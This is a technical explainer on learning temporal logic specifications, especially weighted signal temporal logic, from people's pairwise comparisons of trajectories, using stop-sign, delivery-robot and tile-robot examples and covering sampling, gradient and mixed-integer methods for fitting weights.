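# Learning temporal logic specifications from pairwise preferences over trajectories

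## What is being learned when a person compares two trajectories?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system should behave over time: what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and in what order. Engineers use it to write exact descriptions of tasks or safety rules, called specifications, for robots, vehicles and software. Learning a specification from pairwise preferences means inferring all or part of it from someone who writes no formulas and only says which of two recorded behaviours is better. Most of this research dates from 2021 or later, and it spans robotics and formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems behave correctly.

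Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* that drivers sometimes prefer a rolling stop to a full one at a stop sign. A rolling stop is illegal, so a self-driving car has to stop completely whatever its passenger prefers. But it can legally brake early and gently or late and hard, and it can stop right at the sign or some way short of it. Riders differ over which of these stops they want.

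In Karagulle and colleagues' method, an engineer writes the traffic rule as a formula. A rider watches pairs of simulated stops, all of them legal, and picks the one she prefers in each pair. In their pilot study, eight participants each judged fifty pairs. The learning problem is to find a way of scoring stops so that the chosen stop scores higher than the rejected one in as many pairs as possible, and no illegal stop scores above a legal one. The second condition must hold even though the rider never saw an illegal stop.

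A *trajectory* is a finite record of behaviour of this kind, and a *comparison* is the person's answer about two of them.

### Why ask for comparisons

The rider could in principle write down what she wants in signal temporal logic, the language used for the stop sign, but few people can. According to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), this takes significant skill in formal methods, and language models that translate plain English into formulas still need accurate human supervision. Formulas are also hard to read. The human tests discussed in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) suggest that temporal logic specifications are not inherently interpretable and that experts overestimate how interpretable they are. Even with better translation, a rider may recognize a comfortable stop when she feels one but be unable to describe it in plain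 English.

A person could also demonstrate the behaviour she wants instead of comparing trajectories. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe several problems with demonstrations in robotics. A robot arm is hard to steer by remote control because the interface is noisy and often has fewer degrees of freedom than the arm. Even a competent demonstration shows only what the person did, which may not be what she wants from the machine. For example, people want their autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they do. Other behaviours are impossible for people to demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, because people can recognise a good backflip even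 if they can't move the robot's joints through one.

Yes/no labels come from *membership queries*, which ask whether a single trajectory is acceptable. If all the stops are legal, an honest judge of legality answers yes every time, so the answers don't rank one acceptable stop above another. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) also argue that people are relatively bad at membership queries and mislabel comparisons less often. This is plausible, but the support they cite is indirect. Two of their three references test comparative judgements against rating scales, in developmental research and in the assessment of medical images. In the third, Palan and colleagues describe comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues apply that remark to yes/no labels.

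A comparison is less informative than a demonstration. A choice between two trajectories yields at most one bit, which indicates only which of the two the person prefers. When a person takes the controls to correct a robot, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) likewise treats the corrected trajectory as better than the one the robot had planned, but explicitly not as the person's ideal. Because comparisons provide so little information, Palan and colleagues combined them with demonstrations, using demonstrations to find the rough region of good behaviour and comparisons to refine it. In their study, 15 people trained a robot arm and rated the combination as more successful than a standard method that learns from demonstrations alone.

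### Temporal logic on words

A trajectory that is a sequence of symbols is called a *word*. Shah and colleagues use the example of a robot that moves over coloured tiles: red for lava, blue for water, brown for a dryer and yellow for a charging point. A word lists the tiles in the order the robot visited them.

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, usually shortened to LTLf, describes sets of such words. Its formulas combine basic statements about a single instant ("the robot is on water") by means of "not", "and", "next" and "until". De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define when a formula holds at position i of a word whose last position is n:

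- "next φ" holds at i if i < n and φ holds at i + 1;
- "φ until ψ" holds at i if ψ holds at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

"Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ". A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position. One rule for the tile robot is that after stepping on water, it must visit a dryer before it recharges. In LTLf, this becomes "always, if the robot is on water, then either it does not recharge until it is on a dryer, or it never recharges again".

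Some temporal formulas change meaning on finite words. On an infinite word, "eventually always φ" means that φ holds from some point on. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite word, both this formula and "always eventually φ" mean only that φ holds at the last instant. Conditional formulas such as "always, if ψ, then eventually φ" remain useful.

Each LTLf formula has an equivalent *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA). A DFA has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some accepting states, and a function that maps the current state and the next symbol to the next state. It accepts a word if reading the word from the initial state ends in an accepting state. Three states are enough for the dryer rule. The robot starts in "dry"; water moves it to "wet"; a dryer moves it back to "dry"; charging while wet moves it to "failed", which it never leaves. The accepting states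 are "dry" and "wet".

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) starts from the fact that for every LTLf formula there is a DFA accepting exactly the words that satisfy it. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives the size of this DFA as doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a word has even length by switching state at every symbol, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that no LTLf formula expresses this property. A method that learns an automaton therefore searches a larger space than one that learns an LTLf formula, and it may return a rule that can't be translated into LTLf.

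### Signal temporal logic and robustness

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a language for describing trajectories that are sequences of numbers, called *signals*. Its basic statements have the form f(s(t)) ≥ 0, where s(t) is the value of the signal at time t. For example, "at least two metres away" becomes "distance minus 2 is at least 0". The temporal operators carry a time interval [a, b], measured from the current time, so a formula can express a deadline such as "reach the goal within ten seconds".

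A signal either satisfies or violates an STL formula, and the formula's *robustness*, written ρ, is a number that measures by how much. The calculation starts with the formula's basic statements and works outwards through its structure.

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ 0 | f(s(t)) ≥ 0 | f(s(t)) |
| not φ | φ fails at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
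| φ or ψ | at least one holds at t | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| always φ | φ holds at every t′ in [t+a, t+b] | smallest ρ(φ, t′) in that interval |
| eventually φ | φ holds at some t′ in [t+a, t+b] | largest ρ(φ, t′) in that interval |
| φ until ψ | ψ holds at some t′ in [t+a, t+b], and φ at every moment from t until just before t′ | largest value, over t′, of the minimum of ρ(ψ, t′) and all the earlier ρ(φ, t″) |

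An interval that runs past the end of the recording is cut off there. A signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative, but if its robustness is zero, it may do either.

Karagulle and colleagues give a small example with two numbers at each of four instants, s1 = (1, −1, −2, −2) and s2 = (1, 1, 1, 2). The formula is "eventually (s1 is at most 0 and s2 is at least 0)". The robustness of "s1 is at most 0" is −s1, and that of "s2 is at least 0" is s2 itself. The "and" takes the smaller of the two at each instant:

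- instant 0: min(−1, 1) = −1
- instant 1: min(1, 1) = 1
- instant 2: min(2, 1) = 1
- instant 3: min(2, 2) = 2

"Eventually" takes the largest of these four values, so the robustness is 2. The formula will still hold if every number in the signal shifts by less than 2.

The number also leaves out a lot, since in this example it depends only on the last instant. Any other values at the first three instants would still give 2, provided none of them did better than the last, so two stops that differ all the way up to the sign can tie. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) similarly calls a single numeric value too crude, because the significance of a deviation depends on where it happens. Being 40 centimetres off course, for example, may be perfectly normal where the way is wide. The units are also a problem, because a minimum taken over a distance and a speed compares metres with metres per second.

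The stop-sign rule has a subtler problem, which is that its score cannot rank legal stops. Write d for the distance left to the sign and v for the speed. The rule is "eventually always (d ≥ 0 and v = 0), and always (v ≥ 0)". On a finite recording, as in LTLf, the first half requires only that the car be stopped and not past the sign at the last instant. But "v = 0" is short for "v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0", and the smaller of v and −v is never positive, so every legal stop scores exactly zero. Karagulle and colleagues replace the equation with an indicator that equals plus infinity when the speed is zero and minus infinity otherwise, so that the other parts of the formula decide the score. The clause against reversing needs similar care, since its margin is also zero once the car has stopped. Whoever writes the formula has to notice such problems before riders' comparisons can be useful.

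### Comparisons as data

The simplest comparison data set is a list of trajectory pairs (s⁺, s⁻), with the preferred trajectory first. A ranking can also be converted into such pairs. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns a ranking of P trajectories into P(P − 1)/2 pairs, one for each combination of two trajectories.

People do not always have a preference between two trajectories, and methods handle this differently. Christiano and colleagues let judges answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "cannot compare" answers. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, keep all the answers, labelling each pair as strictly ordered, indifferent or incomparable.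 Discarding the incomparable pairs makes sense if a complete ranking exists and the judge merely failed to see it, whereas keeping them makes sense if the person really has no ranking of those two outcomes.

The usual statistical account of such answers is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Give each trajectory A a score u(A). The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

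If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. A lead of 1 raises it to about 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Since only the difference appears in the formula, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the scores' absolute level. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952 in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. They also note that its main restriction is that one score per object implies one consistent ordering, so the model cannot reproduce circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors.

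Most preference learning in robotics and AI uses this formula to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores behaviour. In the version of Christiano and colleagues, a neural network assigns a reward to each step of a one- or two-second clip, and the clip's score u is the sum of these rewards. Training adjusts the network to make people's answers as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over the data. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot to maximise the predicted reward. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the same method to driving, with annotators choosing the more ethically appropriate of two trajectories. Palan and colleagues use a simpler reward, a weighted sum of features that a designer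 picks in advance.

A temporal logic method can start from the same answers, but in the stop-sign study the score comes from the robustness of the engineer's formula. The method requires only that the preferred stop score higher, and it uses no probabilities. A sum of rewards lets a good stretch of driving make up for a bad moment, whereas under "always" the worst moment determines the score.

### What the answers can determine

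The rider at the stop sign adjusts a formula that someone else wrote. Other methods fix less of the specification in advance, and they require different things from the expert and from the person comparing trajectories.

The least ambitious target is a set of *weights* inside a fixed formula, which are positive numbers attached to the formula's parts and to moments in time. They rescale robustness without changing its sign. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a parametrised utility function for ranking trajectories. The expert must supply the entire formula. The person only compares trajectories, as the weights themselves would mean little to her. The formula already determines which stops are legal, so her answers affect only the order among them.

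*Thresholds and time bounds* are a different matter, because changing them changes which trajectories are acceptable. "Keep two metres away" and "keep three metres away" have the same structure, but no weights will turn one into the other. Shah and colleagues imagine a new car that asks its owner questions to find out the longest journey time she will accept and the smallest distance to other cars that she finds comfortable. The expert supplies a *template*, a formula with blanks where the two numbers go, and a range for each blank. The owner supplies comparisons and some yes/no labels as well. Comparisons alone would not be enough: even if she ranked every possible trip from best to worst, the ranking would not show where on the list the acceptable trips end. (*ILCL* (2025) fills similar blanks from demonstrations, which at least start from behaviour that someone was willing to produce.)

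To connect the two kinds of answer, Shah and colleagues assume that preferences are *membership-respecting*, meaning that the person never ranks an unacceptable trajectory above an acceptable one. A comparison then rules out every candidate specification that accepts the less preferred trajectory and rejects the preferred one. This uses much less of the answer than weight learning does. For example, if the rider compares two stops that every candidate formula accepts, her choice would constrain the scores in weight learning, but it rules out none of the formulas.

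Methods can also learn the *structure* of the specification, meaning which events matter and in what order. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* divides STL learning methods on this basis into template-based and template-free. In the tile example of Shah and colleagues, the engineer tells the robot in advance to avoid lava and reach a charging point, and the learner has to discover the dryer rule as a DFA by searching for the smallest automaton that fits the answers. The expert supplies only the alphabet, which is the list of events that a word can mention, and any known constraints. A learner whose alphabet has no symbol for "dryer" cannot find a rule about dryers. The teacher again gives both comparisons and labels. In these experiments the teacher was a program with randomly generated preferences, so they test the search procedure and not the reliability of people.

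All of this assumes a single line between acceptable and unacceptable. Rahmani and Fu drop that assumption and learn an order over several goals, where neither the goals nor the order is known beforehand. Their example is a robot bee with a limited battery, which may have to wait out rain or a passing bird, so it may not pollinate every flower in the garden. Its owner most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other kind. Her least preferred outcome is that it pollinates nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. She places two outcomes between these, tulips alone and two kinds beginning with daisies or orchids, but cannot rank them against each other. The expert supplies the alphabet of flowers. The owner supplies comparisons, including the answers "equally good" and "cannot be compared", but no yes/no labels. The method returns an automaton whose states carry ranks instead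 of accept and reject. A Bradley–Terry score would misrepresent this owner's preferences because it would have to give the two middle outcomes either different numbers, which would imply that she prefers one, or equal numbers, which would imply that she is indifferent rather than unable to compare them.

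## How do comparisons set the weights inside a given formula?

Ordinary robustness often gives the same score to trajectories that a person would rank differently. Suppose a signal has to become positive within five time steps. One signal is 1 at step 1 and 0 at all other steps, while another is 1 only at step 5. "Eventually" takes the largest value, so both signals score 1, even if the person wants the task done early. *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced *weighted signal temporal logic* (WSTL) to express such preferences. An engineer attaches a positive weight to each part of an "and" or an "or", and to each instant that an "always" or "eventually" covers. If the signal's values are multiplied by weights that start at 1 at step 0 and shrink by 10% at each step, the early signal scores 0.9 and the late one about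 0.59.

Weights can also settle conflicts between rules. In another of their examples, a car has to reach a goal within seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area, but it can only reach the goal by leaving the lane or driving through the blocked area. The weights determine which violation is worse.

Mehdipour and colleagues chose their weights by hand. In one simulation, a robot could visit either of two symmetrically placed regions, and it went to whichever had the larger weight. Karagulle and colleagues observe that end users find the weights hard to interpret, so in their stop-sign study they infer them from comparisons.

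### The weighted score

Karagulle and colleagues multiply each part's score by its weight, then take the minimum or maximum as before. The result, written r, is the *weighted robustness*.

| Formula | Weighted robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ 0 | f(s(t)), as in ordinary STL |
| not φ | −r(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | min(w₁ r(φ, t), w₂ r(ψ, t)) |
| φ or ψ | max(w₁ r(φ, t), w₂ r(ψ, t)) |
| always φ | smallest w(t′) r(φ, t′) in the interval |
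| eventually φ | largest w(t′) r(φ, t′) in the interval |
| φ until ψ | largest value, over t′, of the minimum of u(t′) r(ψ, t′) and v(t′) times the smallest earlier r(φ, t″) |

If every weight is 1, r is the ordinary robustness.

The four-instant signal from the previous section had s1 = (1, −1, −2, −2) and s2 = (1, 1, 1, 2), and the formula was "eventually (s1 is at most 0 and s2 is at least 0)". Karagulle and colleagues give the two conditions joined by "and" the weights 1 and 2, and they give the four instants the weights 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2.

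| Instant | 1 × (−s1) | 2 × s2 | Smaller of the two | Time weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The largest product is 6, so the signal's weighted score is 6. This score comes from instant 2, whereas the unweighted score of 2 came from instant 3. The signal is still guaranteed to satisfy the formula only under shifts of less than 2, so the weighted score is not a safety margin.

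### Why weights cannot change the sign

For every signal and every choice of positive weights, r still has the same sign as the ordinary robustness ρ. The proof starts with the innermost parts of the formula and works outwards, as the calculation does.

- For a basic statement, r and ρ are equal.
- "Not" reverses the sign of both.
- For "and", assume that the claim already holds for the parts. Multiplying a part's score by a positive weight leaves its sign alone. The minimum of several numbers is negative if at least one of them is negative, positive if all of them are positive, and zero otherwise. Its sign therefore depends only on the signs of the parts, and those are the same with and without weights.
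- "Always" is an "and" over instants. "Or" and "eventually" need the same argument with the maximum, and "until" combines the two.

Weighted robustness is therefore *sound*, meaning that a signal with a positive score satisfies the formula and one with a negative score violates it. A trajectory with positive robustness outranks one with negative robustness whatever the rider's answers were, so the method ranks legal stops above illegal ones without ever showing her an illegal stop. Mehdipour and colleagues prove more generally that a rule for combining weights and scores is sound exactly when its result for "and" and "always" has the same sign as the smallest input, and its result for "or" and "eventually" has the same sign as the largest, whenever that input is not zero.

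The weights have to be strictly positive, because a weight of zero on a violated part removes the violation from the score. For example, min(0 × (−1), 1 × 2) = 0.

### Which way a weight acts

Take a delivery robot with two requirements, joined by "and". It must keep a minimum clearance from people, and it must be punctual. Trajectory A meets them with margins of 4 and 1, so it keeps well away from people but only just makes the deadline. Trajectory B has margins of 2 and 2. With weight w₁ on clearance and w₂ on punctuality,

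r(A) = min(4w₁, w₂) and r(B) = min(2w₁, 2w₂).

If w₂ is smaller than w₁, then B scores 2w₂ and A scores at most w₂, so B wins. Otherwise B scores 2w₁, and A scores higher only if both 4w₁ and w₂ are larger than 2w₁. Since 4w₁ always is, A outranks B exactly when w₂ > 2w₁. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, B wins by 2 to 1, and with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, A wins by 3 to 2.

A wins when the weight on punctuality is large, even though it has more clearance and less time to spare, because the smallest product of weight and margin decides the score. A large weight increases the product for a positive margin, which makes it less likely to be the smallest. With a weight of 3 on punctuality, a little spare time is enough, and clearance then decides most comparisons.

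The same thing happens when a controller maximises the score. Suppose the robot has six units to divide between clearance and spare time. The score is highest when the two products are equal. Weights of (1, 1) therefore give margins of 3 and 3, while weights of (1, 3) give 4.5 of clearance and 1.5 of spare time.

The effect of a weight reverses once a requirement fails. Suppose one trajectory misses the deadline by 1, another comes too close to people by 1, and each comfortably meets its other requirement. Under weights (1, 3), the late trajectory scores −3 and the other scores −1, so lateness now counts as the worse failure. For "or" and "eventually", which take the maximum, both effects are reversed.

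| | Formula satisfied | Formula violated |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | a larger weight makes a part less likely to decide the score | a larger weight makes a part's violation count more |
| "or", "eventually" | a larger weight makes a part more likely to decide, and raises the score | a larger weight makes a part less likely to decide |

Papers on WSTL usually describe weights as importance. *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2021) states most directly that parts with larger weights should have more influence on the overall score. Karagulle and colleagues wrote in 2025 that each learned weight quantifies the relative importance of its part or instant, and they used the same phrase in 2026. This description is misleading for a satisfied "and" in both later papers. They multiply scores by weights, as in the table above, so the requirement with the largest weight matters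 least to the ranking, other things being equal.

The original rule of Mehdipour and colleagues did not have this problem. They first divide the weights by their sum, so that each becomes a share w̄. In an "and", a part with a positive score is multiplied by 1 − w̄ and a part with a negative score by w̄. Either way, a larger weight makes the part more likely to decide. In one of their examples, a signal has to stay above 1 (weight 4) and below 3 (weight 2). If it meets both requirements by 0.25, the products are 0.08 and 0.17. If it misses both by 0.25, they are −0.17 and −0.08. The requirement with weight 4 gives the smaller product both times. They also define a version for "and" that uses a weighted geometric mean of the margins when all of them are positive. The three rules give different conditions for preferring the trajectory with more clearance:

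| Rule for a satisfied "and" | A (4, 1) outranks B (2, 2) when |
|---|---|
| Multiply by the weight, take the minimum | the punctuality weight is more than twice the clearance weight |
| Multiply by 1 − w̄, take the minimum | the clearance weight is more than twice the punctuality weight |
| Weighted geometric mean | the clearance weight is larger than the punctuality weight |

When a formula has only two parts, the first two rules can produce exactly the same rankings of satisfying trajectories, because swapping the two weights turns one rule into the other. Choosing the first rule therefore doesn't limit which of these rankings a learner can fit, but it changes what people can conclude from the fitted weights. For example, the 2025 paper learned weights for a formula about Formula 1 races. With cars that did not start or finish left out, it reported that grid position was the most important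 of the five requirements, followed by lap times. If that order runs from the largest weight to the smallest, the requirement ranked first is the least decisive one for races that satisfy the formula.

Weights learned from legal behavior can also be risky when the robot has to violate a requirement. In the driving study, all the stops that riders compared were legal, so their answers shaped the weights only through the weights' effect on satisfied formulas. Suppose someone prefers A to B because she cares about clearance, and the learner returns the weights (1, 3). If the robot later cannot meet both requirements, the same weights will make it come up to 3 units too close to people to avoid being 1 unit late. Nothing in her answers supports that choice, and the sign guarantee does not prevent it because both options are violations.

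Units also affect the weights. Measuring clearance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its margins by 100, so its weight must be 100 times smaller to give the same ranking. It is safer to explain a learned formula by calculating which part decides the score on the trajectories of interest.

### From answers to inequalities

Karagulle and colleagues state the learning problem as follows. Given a formula with unknown weights and a set of pairs (s⁺, s⁻), with the preferred trajectory first, find positive weights w such that

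r(s⁺, w) > r(s⁻, w) for every pair.

This is a *feasibility problem*, so any weights that satisfy all the inequalities are a solution. In the delivery example, a person who prefers A to B has told the learner that w₂/w₁ is above 2. Another trajectory, C, has margins of 3 and 0.5, and by the same kind of calculation it outranks B when w₂/w₁ is above 4. If she prefers B to C, the ratio must lie between 2 and 4, which leaves a wedge of possible weights.

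Some sets of answers have no solution. If she prefers C to B and B to A, the ratio would have to be above 4 and below 2. Her answers imply that C is better than A, but C is worse on both requirements, so no positive weights can produce that order. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replace the feasibility problem with an optimisation problem: choose the weights that put as many pairs as possible in the right order. If some weights satisfy every inequality, any solution to the new problem also solves the original one. If none do, the chosen weights put as few pairs as possible in the wrong order. The optimisation problem always has a solution, because the number of correctly ordered pairs can take only finitely many values.

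A rider might also prefer an illegal stop to a legal one. If the legal stop scores above zero, no weights can reproduce that preference, so the pair counts as one error.

The count ignores how far apart the two trajectories score, so a tie is as wrong as a large reversal and a narrow lead is as good as a wide one. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, the size of the lead determines how probable the answer is. Bayesian methods for learning weights use such probabilities to keep many plausible settings of the weights instead of a single best one.

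### Why weights between 0 and 1 are enough

Weights can be arbitrarily large, so a search over them needs a limit, which comes from a scaling property. Multiplying all the *root weights* (the weights on the outermost weighted operator) by the same positive number α multiplies every trajectory's score by α, so the order of the trajectories stays the same. In the delivery example, the weights (1, 3) and (10, 30) give identical rankings.

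Different inner weights can also produce the same scores. According to Karagulle and colleagues (2026), the weights multiply along the path from the outermost operator down to a basic statement at a particular instant, and only the product acts on the signal. Dividing the weights at one level by some number and multiplying those one level up by the same number therefore leaves the product unchanged.

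Because of these two facts, any set of weights can be brought into the range from 0 to 1. In the four-instant example, the weights on the "and" were (1, 2) and those on "eventually" were (1.5, 0.3, 3, 1.2).

1. Divide the inner weights by the largest of them, 2, which gives (0.5, 1).
2. Multiply the outer weights by 2 to compensate, which gives (3, 0.6, 6, 2.4). The signal still scores 6, and every other signal also keeps its score.
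3. Divide the outer weights, which are the root weights, by the largest of them, 6. They become (0.5, 0.1, 1, 0.4). Every score is now a sixth of what it was, so the order is unchanged.

A deeper formula needs one such step per level, starting from the innermost. So if any positive weights order all the pairs correctly, some weights above 0 and at most 1 do too. If no positive weights order every pair correctly, the same steps still preserve the number of correctly ordered pairs.

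The restriction also shows that a learned weight means little by itself. Many sets of weights give the same ranking, so two riders with different weights may have the same preferences.

### Random sampling

The count is awkward to maximise. It stays flat over whole regions of weights and then jumps, and the nested minimums and maximums divide the space into many pieces with different formulas. Karagulle and colleagues try two approximate methods, and neither guarantees the best possible count. (Exact optimisation of the same count came later, in Karagulle and colleagues' work of 2025.)

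The first method draws weights uniformly at random between 0 and 1, scores every trajectory with each draw, and keeps the draw that orders the most pairs correctly. The driving study used 1,000 draws for each fit. It also aimed for the two scores in each pair to differ by more than 5% of the range of scores over all trajectories. Sampling doesn't require this gap, but a controller built on clearly separated scores will follow the rider's preferences more reliably.

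Sampling works well when many settings fit the answers. In the delivery example, the condition that w₂/w₁ lies between 2 and 4 holds in one eighth of the unit square, so a few dozen draws will almost certainly include one that meets it. But if a formula had ten separate pairs of weights, and the answers confined each pair to a region of that size, only about one draw in a billion would meet all ten conditions, and 1,000 draws would probably include none. This matters for long recordings, because an "always" over a hundred instants has a hundred weights. Still, in the driving study, sampling was about as accurate as the gradient method and much faster.

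### Gradient descent and the danger of smoothing

Gradient descent starts from one setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction reduces an error. The count gives it no direction, since a small change in the weights usually leaves the count as it was. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replace the right-or-wrong verdict on each pair with a smooth curve,

1 / (1 + exp(M (r(s⁺) − r(s⁻) − ε))).

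The value is near 0 when the preferred trajectory leads by clearly more than ε and near 1 when it trails. A large M makes the curve steep, and a small shift ε (0.01 in their experiments) discourages ties. They sum these values over all pairs and add a term, log(1 + θ exp(‖w‖² − ‖w₀‖²)), that penalises weights w that grow much larger than the starting weights w₀. This term replaces the limit at 1. It does not restrict the sign of the weights, so an implementation also has to keep them positive for the proof of soundness to apply. Because the method can get stuck in a poor solution, they started it eleven times, ten from random weights and once from ordinary STL.

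The minimums and maximums cause a further difficulty. A minimum passes on only its smallest input, so the gradient reaches only the weights that helped decide the score and is zero for all the others. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe software that turns a formula into a network of elementary operations, so that standard machine-learning tools can calculate the gradients, and that can replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. One choice is the *softmax*,

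Σ xᵢ exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxᵢ),

which is a weighted average of the inputs. At β = 0 it is the plain average, and as β grows it approaches the true maximum. The *softmin* has −β in place of β. Karagulle and colleagues build a weighted version of this network and use both approximations.

A softmax average can have a different sign from the maximum it approximates. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a signal has to exceed 1 at some point and its margins at the four relevant instants are 0.1, 0, −1 and −2. The true robustness is 0.1, so the signal satisfies the formula, but the softmax with β = 1 gives −0.202 because the two large negative margins pull the average down. The error is more dangerous when all the signs are reversed. An "always" formula with margins −0.1, 0, 1 and 2 has a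 true robustness of −0.1, but its softmin is +0.202. A trajectory that breaks a safety rule at one instant would then get a positive score, and could outrank one that obeys the rule throughout.

Nesting makes the approximation worse. *STLCG++* (2025) points out that software that processes a signal one instant at a time applies each softmax to the result of the previous one. Early values are therefore averaged more times than later ones, which artificially shrinks the early values' gradients. The usual alternative, (1/β) log Σ exp(βxᵢ), gives the same result nested or not, but it overestimates the maximum, so it can make a violated "eventually" look satisfied. For example, with β = 1, four margins of −0.1 give about 1.29.

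Several methods limit the sign errors that smoothing causes. Mehdipour and colleagues use the logarithmic formula for minimums and the softmax for maximums. Neither approximation exceeds the exact value, so a positive smoothed score still proves that the signal satisfies the formula, but a negative one no longer proves a violation. Li and colleagues instead rescale the inputs before averaging, so that the largest has a fixed size h. In their example this gives 0.073, which has the right sign. *TLINet* (2024) gives the condition under which this "sparse softmax" of n values always has the right sign: h exp(βh) > (n − 1)/(eβ). With h = 1 and a hundred instants, β = 2.7 is enough.

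A correct sign is not enough for learning from comparisons, though, because the scores must also rank the signals correctly. A second signal with a margin of 0.09 at all four instants has a true robustness of 0.09, below the first signal's 0.1, but the sparse softmax gives it 0.09 and the first signal 0.073. Both signs are correct, but the order is reversed, so a learner that relied on these scores would draw the wrong conclusion from comparing the two signals.

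Karagulle and colleagues set β to 10¹⁰, which makes the softmax practically equal to the true maximum. This avoids the sign errors but brings back the zero gradients. They list lowering β as one remedy when the method fails to converge, but warn that it may compromise soundness. The risk is manageable if the smoothing is used only during the search, because one can then recompute all the scores from the learned weights with true minimums and maximums. Those scores are sound for any positive weights, even if the smoothing led the search to poor ones.

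### Rules whose score never exceeds zero

Neither solver can learn anything from legal trajectories that all score exactly zero, because any weight times zero is zero. For example, every legal stop scores zero under the requirement "speed equals zero". Karagulle and colleagues found such formulas common in driving, where rules refer to full stops, traffic lights and the presence of pedestrians.

The plus-or-minus-infinity indicator used at the stop sign works for any formula of the form "φ₁, and always f(s) = 0". The indicator becomes a Boolean signal b in the recording, and the new formula is "φ₁, and always b". If f(s) = 0 fails even once, the whole score is minus infinity. Weights don't change infinite values, so the rule is as strict as before, and the comparisons can now set the weights inside φ₁.

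The drawback is that every violation of the equation scores minus infinity, whether the car creeps past the stopping point at walking pace or drives through at full speed. This doesn't matter as long as riders compare only legal stops, but the formula can't identify the lesser of two violations.

An engineer could instead require the speed to stay below a small tolerance, say 0.05 metres per second. Legal stops would then have positive scores, but if this requirement had a weight of 1, none could score above 0.05 and most would tie at that value. For the other requirements to affect the score of most legal stops, this one would need a very large weight, which would also make any breach of it count heavily.

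## Can the best-fitting weights be computed exactly?

Neither random sampling nor gradient descent shows how close its weights are to the best ones. If the best of 1,000 samples puts 29 of 35 pairs in the right order, the rider may have contradicted herself, or the sampler may have missed weights that fit all 35. An exact method would show which happened. In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues showed how to write the weight-learning problem as a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), a type of problem that existing solvers can solve exactly.

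A MILP maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers (here always 0 or 1). A solver first lets those variables take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. The optimum of this program is an upper bound on the true optimum. The solver then splits the problem into cases by fixing variables at 0 or 1, and drops any case whose bound is no better than the best complete solution so far. Once no cases are left, that solution is provably optimal. This can take a very long time, because each extra 0–1 variable can double the number of cases.

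### Products of unknowns

The minimums and maximums in a formula fit this format if the weights are known, but unknown weights make the problem harder. In the four-instant example, the value of s2 at instant 2 is multiplied by a weight of the "and" and then by a weight of the "eventually". If the learner has to find both weights, its constraints contain a product of two variables, and each further operator on the way to the root of the formula adds another factor.

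Such products prevent a solver from getting the upper bound quickly. Linear programming relies on the fact that when linear constraints allow two points, they also allow the point halfway between them. A constraint that the product of two weights be at most 4 lacks this property, because it allows (1, 4) and (4, 1) but forbids their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5), whose product is 6.25. With products, a solver also has to cut the ranges of the weights into small pieces, which is much slower.

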